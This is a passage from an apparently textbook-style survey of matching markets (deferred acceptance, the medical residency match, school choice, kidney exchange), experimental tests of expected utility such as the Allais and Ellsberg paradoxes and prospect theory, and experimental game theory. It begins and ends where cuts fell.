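1. Dina and Farah apply to City, and Eli applies to Lake. City holds Farah and rejects Dina.
2. Dina applies to Lake, which prefers her and rejects Eli.
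3. Eli applies to City, which prefers him and rejects Farah.
4. Farah applies to Lake, which keeps Dina, and then to Hill, which has a free post.

Eli goes to City, Dina to Lake and Farah to Hill. This procedure is called *deferred acceptance* because no hospital makes a final decision until the applications stop.

The result is always *stable*, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If a doctor prefers another hospital to her own, she has already applied there and been rejected for someone it liked better. Hospitals only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so that hospital still prefers the doctor it ended up with. For example, Farah would rather be at City, but City prefers Eli.

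The procedure is also strategy-proof for the doctors. A doctor who ranks an ambitious choice first loses nothing if that hospital rejects her, because the next hospital considers her as if she had applied there from the start. Hospitals can sometimes gain by lying. The result can also depend on which side proposes, because that side gets its best stable result. Without Farah and Hill, for example, Dina would get City and Eli would get Lake, so both doctors would have their first choice. If the hospitals made the offers instead, City would get Eli and Lake would get Dina, which is the best result for both hospitals.

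### The medical match

In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for interns by hiring them earlier and earlier, until some students had posts two years before they graduated. Medical schools stopped this by withholding students' records until an agreed date. Hospitals then began making offers that expired within hours, so students had to accept or refuse before they knew what other offers they might get.

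In 1952 hospitals and students began submitting rankings of each other to a central office. Students had successfully protested against the first proposed procedure because it could punish them for ranking hospitals honestly. In 1984 Alvin Roth showed that its replacement was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. The procedure was therefore invented without the theory, but the theory helps explain why it lasted. Roth later studied regional schemes for placing young doctors in Britain. Both schemes that produced stable matches survived, while doctors and hospitals abandoned four of the six that did not. The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if people leave a scheme when they can find better partners outside it.

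By the 1990s many couples were graduating together and wanted posts in the same city, and students suspected that the procedure favoured hospitals. Roth and the software designer Elliott Peranson built a new version in which applicants propose and couples can rank pairs of posts. With couples, a stable match may not exist, so no theorem guaranteed that the program would find one, but it always did in trials on rankings from earlier years. They also found that letting applicants propose changed the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. The match has used their algorithm since 1998.

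In 2026 the match run by the National Resident Matching Program offered 44,344 posts, and 48,050 applicants submitted final rankings (AMA, *Largest Match Day on record*, 2026). The year before, 99.4% of posts were filled, according to a letter from the program (NRMP, 2025).

### A monopoly on new doctors?

Because applicants agree in advance to accept their assigned post, they can't use one offer to negotiate a better one. In 2002 a group of doctors sued the organisers and hospitals, claiming that the match held down pay. Congress blocked such claims in 2004 by exempting matching programmes from antitrust law.

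In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill, with a companion in the House, that would repeal the exemption but keep the match. *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report published in March, calls the match a monopoly. It finds that residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half the median wage of a nurse practitioner, and that over 95% of hospitals pay all new residents the same, whatever their specialty.

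The NRMP replies that it doesn't set salaries or limit negotiations over them, and that pay is low because of federal funding and because applicants outnumber posts. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin showed in a 2006 model that hospitals may pay less, and more uniformly, if they must set a salary before they know which doctor they will get. But Muriel Niederle and Roth found that pay during later training was no lower in medical specialties that used a match than in those that did not. Roth helped design the algorithm, so he has an interest in the answer. Residents may also accept low pay because they need the training to get a licence.

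One argument for the bill is probably mistaken. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026) claims that roughly 20% of US medical graduates fail to secure a post each year. About that share of all applicants, including people trained abroad, went unmatched in 2026. Among final-year students at US medical schools, about 98% found a place in 2025, according to NRMP.

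Other recent lawsuits concern applications rather than the matching algorithm. In August 2026 a doctor accused the Association of American Medical Colleges of monopolising application platforms and overcharging for them (Varona, 2026, *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says*). Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, traces the dispute to the ease of applying electronically, which has overloaded the interview stage. Deferred acceptance solves the problem of too many offers in too little time, but it can't help a hospital decide whom to interview.

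### Schools and kidneys

Many cities used to give each school's places permanently to students who ranked it first, then consider second choices for any places left. Under this rule, in the example above, Farah would get City and Eli would get Lake. Dina would be rejected by City, find Lake already full, and end up at Hill. She could have got Lake by falsely ranking it first. Boston used such a rule, and one group of parents there met to share advice on how to game it. Families who didn't know the tricks lost places to those who did, and in 2005 the city switched to deferred acceptance.

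New York had adopted a version for its high schools in 2003. The number of pupils assigned to a school they had not listed fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000 in the first year. Part of this improvement came from letting families list twelve schools instead of five.

Stability can keep pupils out of schools they prefer. Dina and Eli would both like to swap places, but the rules prevent this because City would rather have Farah than Dina, and Farah would rather be at City. This is a good reason to forbid the swap if City is a hospital choosing its staff, but a weaker one if City is a school that ranks children by how far away they live. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Roth estimated in 2009 that more than 4,000 New York pupils could have had a school they preferred without making any other pupil worse off.

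Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood type or tissue. Two patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. A donor can legally back out after his own partner has received a kidney, so surgeons usually perform all the operations in a small exchange at once, which requires four operating rooms for two pairs. In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published methods for finding the best combinations of exchanges, and soon worked with surgeons to set up a programme in New England. From 2007 surgeons also arranged long chains that start with a donor who asks for nothing in return. These can proceed one operation at a time, because a patient whose donor never arrives still has her own donor and can try again. By the end of the 2010s American hospitals were performing about a thousand exchange transplants a year.

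Patients and donors have little reason to lie, but hospitals have an incentive to hold back their easiest pairs. They often match these internally and send only the difficult ones to national programmes. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing this could increase the number of exchange transplants by at least a quarter.

### Do people tell the truth when they should?

Strategy-proof rules work as intended only if people believe that honesty is safe. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a matching task for money just after they took part in the real residency match. Honest ranking was the best strategy, but 23% misreported their preferences.

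Misreporting is harder to detect in real matches because researchers rarely know what people truly want. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found an exception among Israeli psychology students applying for graduate degrees, who could rank the same course with and without a scholarship. Nearly a fifth of those the researchers could check ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. A few may have had private reasons for refusing the money. Most probably thought that they were unlikely to win a scholarship and that asking for one would hurt their chances of admission, which it cannot do under deferred acceptance.

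Many such mistakes are harmless, since a student who leaves out a scholarship she would never have won loses nothing, but others cost students thousands of dollars. Simpler procedures may help. In 2017 Shengwu Li explained why people make fewer mistakes in an open auction with a rising price than in a sealed second-price auction, although honesty is the best strategy in both. In the open auction, a bidder only has to check whether the current price is below her value, and once the price passes her value, she can see that staying in could only lose her money.

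## Do people choose among risks as the axioms require?

Over lunch during the Paris conference of May 1952, Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of his own axioms. Allais's question became the most famous counterexample to expected utility theory.

### Allais's two choices

Allais published the problem in 1953, with prizes in francs. (100 million francs was then worth about $285,000.) You choose between A and B, and separately between C and D:

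| | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. In the first pair they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and in the second the chances look nearly equal, so they go for the larger prize. If they maximize expected utility, choosing A implies

*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100) + 0.01*u*(0),

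and subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0).

Choosing D implies

0.10*u*(500) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) leaves

0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100).

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices.

Savage decided that he had made a mistake. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets, which gives the same chances:

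| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | Nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 500 million | Nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 bring the same result whichever gamble Savage picks, so he thought he should ignore them. Each choice is then between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to D. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he never explained why the new way of looking at the choice was right and the old one wrong. Someone else could study the same table, prefer the 10-in-11 chance, and switch from A to B instead.

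Allais thought the axiom was wrong. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant his example to address how a rational person should choose, not how ordinary people do, since almost everyone at the conference had already conceded that the theory described ordinary people badly. For Allais, rationality requires only a consistent ranking, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and never preferring a gamble with plainly worse chances. People who choose A and D can meet all three conditions. A very prudent person has a good reason to want the certainty of A, and neither C nor D offers certainty. Allais also argued that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so an 11% chance of 100 million is worth more to a prudent person when the other 89% also brings 100 million than when it brings nothing. Mongin thinks these reasons show only that a rational person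 may choose A and D, not that they must.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed students written versions of both arguments, and most of those who had broken the axiom kept to their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that many people say they want their choices to obey such axioms, and revise those choices after seeing that they conflict with the axioms. So people regard some of their violations as mistakes but stand by others after reflection.

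### How robust is the effect?

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and eventually reported that 46% of the answers he analysed violated expected utility theory. In five better-controlled studies between 1968 and 1979, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%. By then, according to Mongin, the Allais paradox had become a standard refutation of the theory as a description of behaviour.

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It appears most often with huge imaginary prizes. In one Dutch study they included, 34% of a general-population sample made Allais's choices for imaginary millions, but only 7% of students did so for small sums of real money. When experimenters split the probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes, instead of assigning them 10% and 1%, the opposite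 pattern (B and C) often becomes more common.

How experimenters present the gambles also affects what people choose. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, 44% of subjects chose A and D when they saw the gambles in Allais's form, but only 11% did when Conlisk broke them into stages, much as Savage had done. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that the staged form makes the problem easier. It also draws attention away from the certainty of A, which Allais thought a prudent person should care about.

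There is a similar dispute about the *common ratio effect*, another pattern that Allais found. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but if we divide both chances by four, most prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This also violates independence. However, dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random errors of the same size will reverse the second choice more often than the first. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking 900 people what amounts would make them indifferent, and found no systematic effect.

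Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that such valuations can also mislead. They count an effect only if more than half the subjects choose the safe option in the first pair and more than half choose the risky one in the second, a pattern that ordinary mistakes would not produce. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data both figures are 10%, probably because earlier experimenters mostly used numbers that favour the effect. People do violate independence systematically, but only for some kinds of gambles.

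### Unknown probabilities

The probabilities in Allais's gambles are known, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some are unknown. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Would you rather win $100 if you draw a red ball, or if you draw a black one? Would you rather win $100 if you draw a red or yellow ball, or if you draw a black or yellow one?

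Most people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. If they were using probabilities, the first choice would imply that red is more likely than black, and the second that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins under either option. So no probabilities fit both choices, whatever the person's utilities. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle and suggest that people treat known chances differently from unknown ones. Ellsberg reported that Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey, who had both helped to identify the independence axiom, violated the principle cheerfully.

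In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained such choices by supposing that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, but a bet on black might never win. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, but a bet on red or yellow might win with a probability of only 1/3.

Howard Raiffa objected that this caution achieves nothing if a coin toss decides which of the two choices counts. The popular bets then win with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = ½. If the unknown chance of black is *b*, the unpopular bets win with probability ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*), which is also ½. This is a strong argument when someone faces both choices together, but someone who faces only one can't cancel the uncertainty this way.

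### Small bets and large ones

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the usual form of the theory also has trouble with small bets, so economists cannot treat the fortunes in Allais's example as a special case.

Suppose Nora would refuse an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she was. Suppose also that her utility depends on her total wealth, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer. Let *h* be the utility she would lose with her first $100.

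1. Because she refuses the bet, gaining $110 adds at most *h*.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse. So the second $110 adds no more than the last $100 of the first, which is at most 10/11 of *h*. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before. No gain, however large, can therefore add more than *h*(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11*h*.
3. If she were $200 poorer, she would refuse again. So the third $100 lost costs at least as much as the $110 above it, which consists of the second $100 and a tenth of the first. Continuing downwards, successive losses of $100 cost at least *h*, *h*, 1.1*h*, 1.2*h*, 1.31*h* and so on. Ten of them cost more than 14*h*.

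Nora must therefore refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any sum whatever, even a billion dollars.

Few people would refuse the first bet at every level of wealth, but Rabin proved similar results from weaker assumptions. Someone who refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000 must also refuse an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670 when her wealth is $340,000.

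Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require utility to depend on total wealth. A defender of the axioms can assign utilities to gains and losses instead, in which case Rabin's argument fails. But Nora would then value the same final wealth differently depending on where she started, which many economists would find hard to recommend.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already proposed using gains and losses in 1979, in *prospect theory*. Their original formula sometimes implied that people would choose a plainly worse gamble, and in 1992 they corrected this. In the later version, the value of a gamble with outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is

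*V* = *π*₁*v*(*x*₁) + … + *π*ₙ*v*(*x*ₙ).

Here *x*ᵢ is a change from a reference point, usually the person's present position. Kahneman and Tversky estimated from their experiments that *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and *v*(−*x*) = −2.25*x*^0.88 for losses. A loss therefore hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases (*loss aversion*), and each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

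The numbers *π*ᵢ are decision weights, which replace the probabilities. They come from a curve

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, the weight of an outcome is *w*(the chance of at least that much) minus *w*(the chance of more). For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead. On this curve, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%, so the step from 99% to certainty matters far more than the step from 10% to 11%.

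Kahneman and Tversky's probability weights can explain Allais's choices. Let *R* be the value of 500 million francs divided by the value of 100 million, with nothing worth 0. Under expected utility, A is better when *R* is below 1.1 and D is better when *R* is above 1.1, so nobody should choose both. With the weights, A is better when *R* is below about 1.47 and D is better when *R* is above about 1.05, so anyone whose *R* falls between those values chooses both. However, Kahneman and Tversky's estimated value curve gives *R* = 4.1, so explaining choices between sums this large requires a curve that flattens much faster.

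Prospect theory also avoids Rabin's absurd conclusion. On the same estimates, someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning at least about $2,700.

The curve predicts a *fourfold pattern* in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. The pattern fits people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

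In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the original result for 94% of the questions, though it was often weaker. They kept the original method, so the choices were again hypothetical. The study is therefore better evidence that people answer similarly across countries than that they would act this way with their savings.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than anyone had used before. They used a computer to search for the utility curve that best predicted the choices, then for the best combination of a value curve and a weighting curve. Prospect theory predicted better than expected utility, but models in which the value of a gamble could depend on the alternative did better still. Their preferred model mixes two value curves and two weighting curves, in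 proportions that depend on both gambles. This is a problem for both prospect theory and expected utility, since each theory values a gamble independently of the alternative. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) also reports patterns that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain.

### Attitudes to risk, or trouble with arithmetic?

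These formulas may describe the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth, rather than feelings about risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, so anyone who understands it should value it at $2.50. Yet Oprea's subjects overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who did so most with mirrors tended to do so with lotteries too. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from this difficulty.

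Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. The similarity came from the three quarters of subjects who had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These subjects also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as subjects in earlier studies. Mistaking the mirrors for lotteries would explain why they valued the two alike.

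In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the pattern disappears among the remaining quarter only for the median subject; the average valuations of mirrors still show it. So some people who passed the test still misjudged mirrors, but this falls short of his original claim that people value lotteries and mirrors almost identically. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he adds that he never rejected prospect theory as a description, and was asking what it describes.

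The answer affects what a financial adviser should do. If people overvalue a 1% chance because they can't work out what it is worth, the adviser should help them with the calculation. If they care about small chances for their own sake, the adviser has less reason to correct them.

### Can it be rational to break the axiom?

Evidence that people violate independence does not show that they should. Kahneman and Tversky called the departures from expected utility that they described "normatively unacceptable", and thought people would normally correct them when they noticed the inconsistency.

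The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person has to decide how much a chance of doing better is worth compared with a guarantee of not doing badly. Her utilities measure how much she wants each outcome and her probabilities measure how likely she thinks it is, but neither settles how she should make this tradeoff. Buchak represents the tradeoff with a function *r*. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least the better outcome.

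Suppose a cautious person has *r*(*p*) = *p*² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, 100 million and 500 million. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore chooses A over B and D over C, as Allais thought a prudent person might. The mathematics resembles that of prospect theory, but Buchak's *r* represents a considered attitude to risk, not a misjudgement of probability.

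One reply is that such a person will sometimes pay to remain ignorant. Suppose she has chosen A, and someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven before she makes a final decision. If it is, she must choose between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. She values the second at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will switch. But planning to switch in that case is equivalent to choosing gamble B, which she now thinks is worse than A. Unless she can commit to A, she would pay a small amount not to hear the news, even though it is free and true. Someone who maximizes expected utility never has this reason to refuse free information.

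Buchak accepts that avoiding free information can be rational, because evidence can lead a person to a decision that turns out badly, and a cautious person gives that possibility more weight. Her critics can answer that a cautious person who learns the news about the tickets is better informed about the choice at hand and will later be glad to have learned it.

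## Do people play games as the theory predicts?

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher had two of their acquaintances at RAND play an early version of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which are in cents with Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
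| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The economist Armen Alchian played Row and the mathematician John Williams played Column. Both knew when the game would end, so in equilibrium they would have defected in every round, earning Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Instead, both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds, and Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Full cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. According to an anecdote reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

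Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people don't play Nash equilibria and tend to split the difference instead. Nash replied that the two men had played one long game, not 100 separate ones. Cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting forever, is very nearly an equilibrium over 100 rounds, and an exact equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will end. Nash was surprised only by how little the players had earned: "One would have thought them more rational." Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their interpretation.

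Nash was right about the design, but the exact prediction for a game of known length was still constant defection. He defended the theory by assuming a limit on human reasoning, that nobody could reason back through 100 rounds. He also suggested a better test, in which players keep changing partners and learn nothing about earlier choices until the end. Later experimenters rotated partners, and cooperation typically fell with practice to around a fifth of choices, much closer to the prediction.

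In 1952 Nash and three other mathematicians, including John Milnor, ran bargaining games with several players and found mixed support for the theories they tested. They recommended not having the same people play together repeatedly and avoiding symmetrical games, in which players tended to agree on equal shares. *A Beautiful Mind*, Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, describes Milnor as particularly disillusioned by the results. He lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction, according to a passage quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015).

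### Cooperation without a known end

Luce and Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some early experimenters found so little cooperation that they rejected the conjecture. Lave (1960) found more cooperation in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique.

Modern experimenters often use a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. The probability of another round then serves as the discount factor δ. In a 2011 experiment of this kind by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, students played many repeated games with changing partners. When δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation became rare as the students gained experience. When cooperation was an equilibrium, it became more common in some versions of the game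 but not in others.

Risk dominance explains much of the difference. With the payoffs of the two suspects described earlier, silence can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. But if you think your partner is equally likely to always confess or to stay silent until you confess, staying silent until your partner confesses is worth more than always confessing only if δ is at least 0.6. In a 2018 survey covering more than 150,000 choices, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate more when δ is further above this second threshold, though even then cooperation is not guaranteed.

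### Refusing free money

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest such amount.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze tested this in 1982 with 21 pairs of German economics students, who divided sums of up to 10 marks. The average offer was about 37%, and the most common offer was half. When the students played again a week later, responders rejected about a quarter of the offers. In later experiments, people usually offered 40% to 50%, and responders rejected about half of the offers below 20%.

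Proposers who care only about money may still offer a lot if they expect low offers to be rejected. When experimenters remove the right to refuse, people give less, though many still give something. Rejections are harder to reconcile with an interest in money alone, because the responder moves last and doesn't have to worry about how the proposer will react. In villages in north-east India, however, rejections almost disappeared when Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) raised the sum from a couple of hours' income to about 200 days' income.

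Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small societies of farmers, herders and foragers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted nearly everything, much as the selfish model predicts. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets or relied more on working together, while an individual's age, sex or wealth predicted little. These patterns fit better with people bringing the customs of their own society to an unfamiliar game than with one universal taste for fairness.

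### How far ahead do people reason?

In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won a prize. Nobody should choose more than 67, since two thirds of the average can't be higher than that. If everyone understands this, nobody should choose more than 44, and repeating the argument leads to the only equilibrium, where everyone chooses 0. The average in the first round was about 37, with many choices near 33 and 22. Choices fell over the next three rounds, but most players did not choose 0. When the *Financial Times* ran the same contest for its readers in 1997, the winning number was 13. A player who knew the theory and chose 0 would have lost both times, because the best choice depends on how many steps of this reasoning other players follow.

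In the *centipede game*, two players take turns to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pile of money, or to pass. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used these payoffs in their four-move version:

| Game ends | First player gets | Second player gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player takes at once | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
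| Second player takes | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| First player takes | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Second player takes | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. At the last move, the second player gets more by taking, so the first player should take one move earlier. By backward induction, the first player should therefore take at the very first move, but 93% of first players passed. A 2015 replication found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster, but even experienced players did not consistently follow it.

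One explanation is that a few people are altruists who pass, and selfish players imitate them for a while because the pile keeps growing. Kreps and Wilson's model of the chain store relies on this reasoning. Another explanation, from EconPort, is that some players experiment or press the wrong key.

Chess players are used to looking ahead, but two studies of them found conflicting results. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that most of their players took the money at the first move, including every grandmaster. In 2011, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players rarely did so, and none of their 16 grandmasters did. Many of the same players performed well in a counting game that requires only backward induction. This suggests that people can pass because of what they expect others to do, rather than because they can't do the reasoning.

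### Where the predictions succeed

In equilibrium, a tennis player should win equally often when serving to either side of the service box, since otherwise she should use the better side more. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders examined ten matches between leading professionals and found nearly equal success rates, although the players switched sides slightly too often for their choices to be random. Wooders and two colleagues later examined almost half a million serves and found that the theory fits men's play very closely and women's somewhat less well, and fits higher-ranked players better.

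Football penalties allow a more precise test. Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 professional penalties and recorded how often kickers scored, with shots grouped into two sides:

| | Keeper covers the kicker's weaker side | Keeper covers the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Given these rates, the minimax theorem implies that kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time and keepers should cover it 42.0% of the time. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%. These averages could hide different habits among individual players, but the agreement is impressive because the calculation doesn't use how often players chose each side.

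Markets also often perform as predicted. In experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962, students received cards with private costs or values and traded by calling out bids and offers. After a few trading periods, prices settled near the level at which supply equals demand. But the trading rules may explain this result more than the traders do. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that computer traders making random bids, barred only from trading at a loss, captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

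In 1991, Roth and three colleagues compared a market with the ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. When nine buyers competed for one seller's item, the seller soon received almost the whole gain in every city, as equilibrium predicts. In the ultimatum game, offers stayed far above the minimum. The results therefore depend on what a person can achieve alone, and a buyer who bids low can't make the outcome fairer.

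### One changed payoff

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt compared games in which people played as the theory predicts with versions that differed in a payoff. People behaved quite differently in the altered versions, and the predictions failed.

In one pair of Goeree and Holt's games, two travellers separately claim between 180 and 300 cents for identical lost luggage. The airline pays each of them the lower claim, then transfers a fixed reward from the higher claimant to the lower one. If your partner claims 300, you do better by claiming 299. Your partner should then claim 298, and so on, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. With a reward of 180 cents, about 80% of subjects claimed 180. With a reward of 5 cents, about 80% claimed 300. The equilibrium is the same in both games, but making the higher claim costs far less in the second.

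Another pair began with a game in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. Goeree and Holt then raised one of Row's payoffs from 80 cents to $3.20:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes up | $3.20, $0.40 | $0.40, $0.80 |
| Row goes down | $0.40, $0.80 | $0.80, $0.40 |

Row's equilibrium strategy is still to go up half the time, because that keeps Column indifferent between left and right. In the original game 48% of Row players went up, but with the larger prize 96% did. When Goeree and Holt cut the prize to 44 cents, only 8% did. These results contradict the equilibrium prediction but fit the common-sense expectation that a larger prize attracts people.

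### Models that allow for mistakes

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, but costly ones are less common. The usual formula for the probability of choosing option A over B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ[*U*(A) − *U*(B)])),

where *U* is expected utility. At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. Each player also correctly allows for the other's mistakes.

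Suppose Row goes up with probability *p* and Column goes left with probability *q* in the $3.20 game. Going up earns Row 3.2*q* − 0.4 dollars more than going down, and going left earns Column 0.4 − 0.8*p* dollars more than going right. If λ = 5, the probabilities that satisfy both formulas are about *p* = 0.82 and *q* = 0.22. Row goes up more often because the large prize means that going down by mistake loses more money. The model also helps explain the travellers' claims, because claiming too much loses little money when the penalty is small.

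*Level-k* models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. In Nagel's game, random choices average 50, so level-1 players choose about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Many of her subjects chose numbers near these.

In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels. The share of people at level *k* is

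*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ)τ^*k*/*k*!,

where τ is the average level, often about 1.5. In the $3.20 game, this puts 22% of people at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-1 Row expects $1.80 from going up and $0.60 from going down, so she goes up, and so does every higher level. With half of level 0 going up as well, the total is 89%. A level-1 Column expects $0.60 from either side and chooses at random, while higher levels expect Row to go up and therefore go right. So 28% of Columns go left.

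| | Row goes up | Column goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Quantal response, λ = 5 | 82% | 22% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

Both replacements predict Row much better than Nash does, but Nash predicts Column best. No value of λ would raise Row's figure above about 85%. A different τ could fit Row better, though choosing a new value for every game makes a model less informative.

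Neither model explains by itself why people refuse free money. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality. In their model, a player who gets *x* when the other gets *y* has utility

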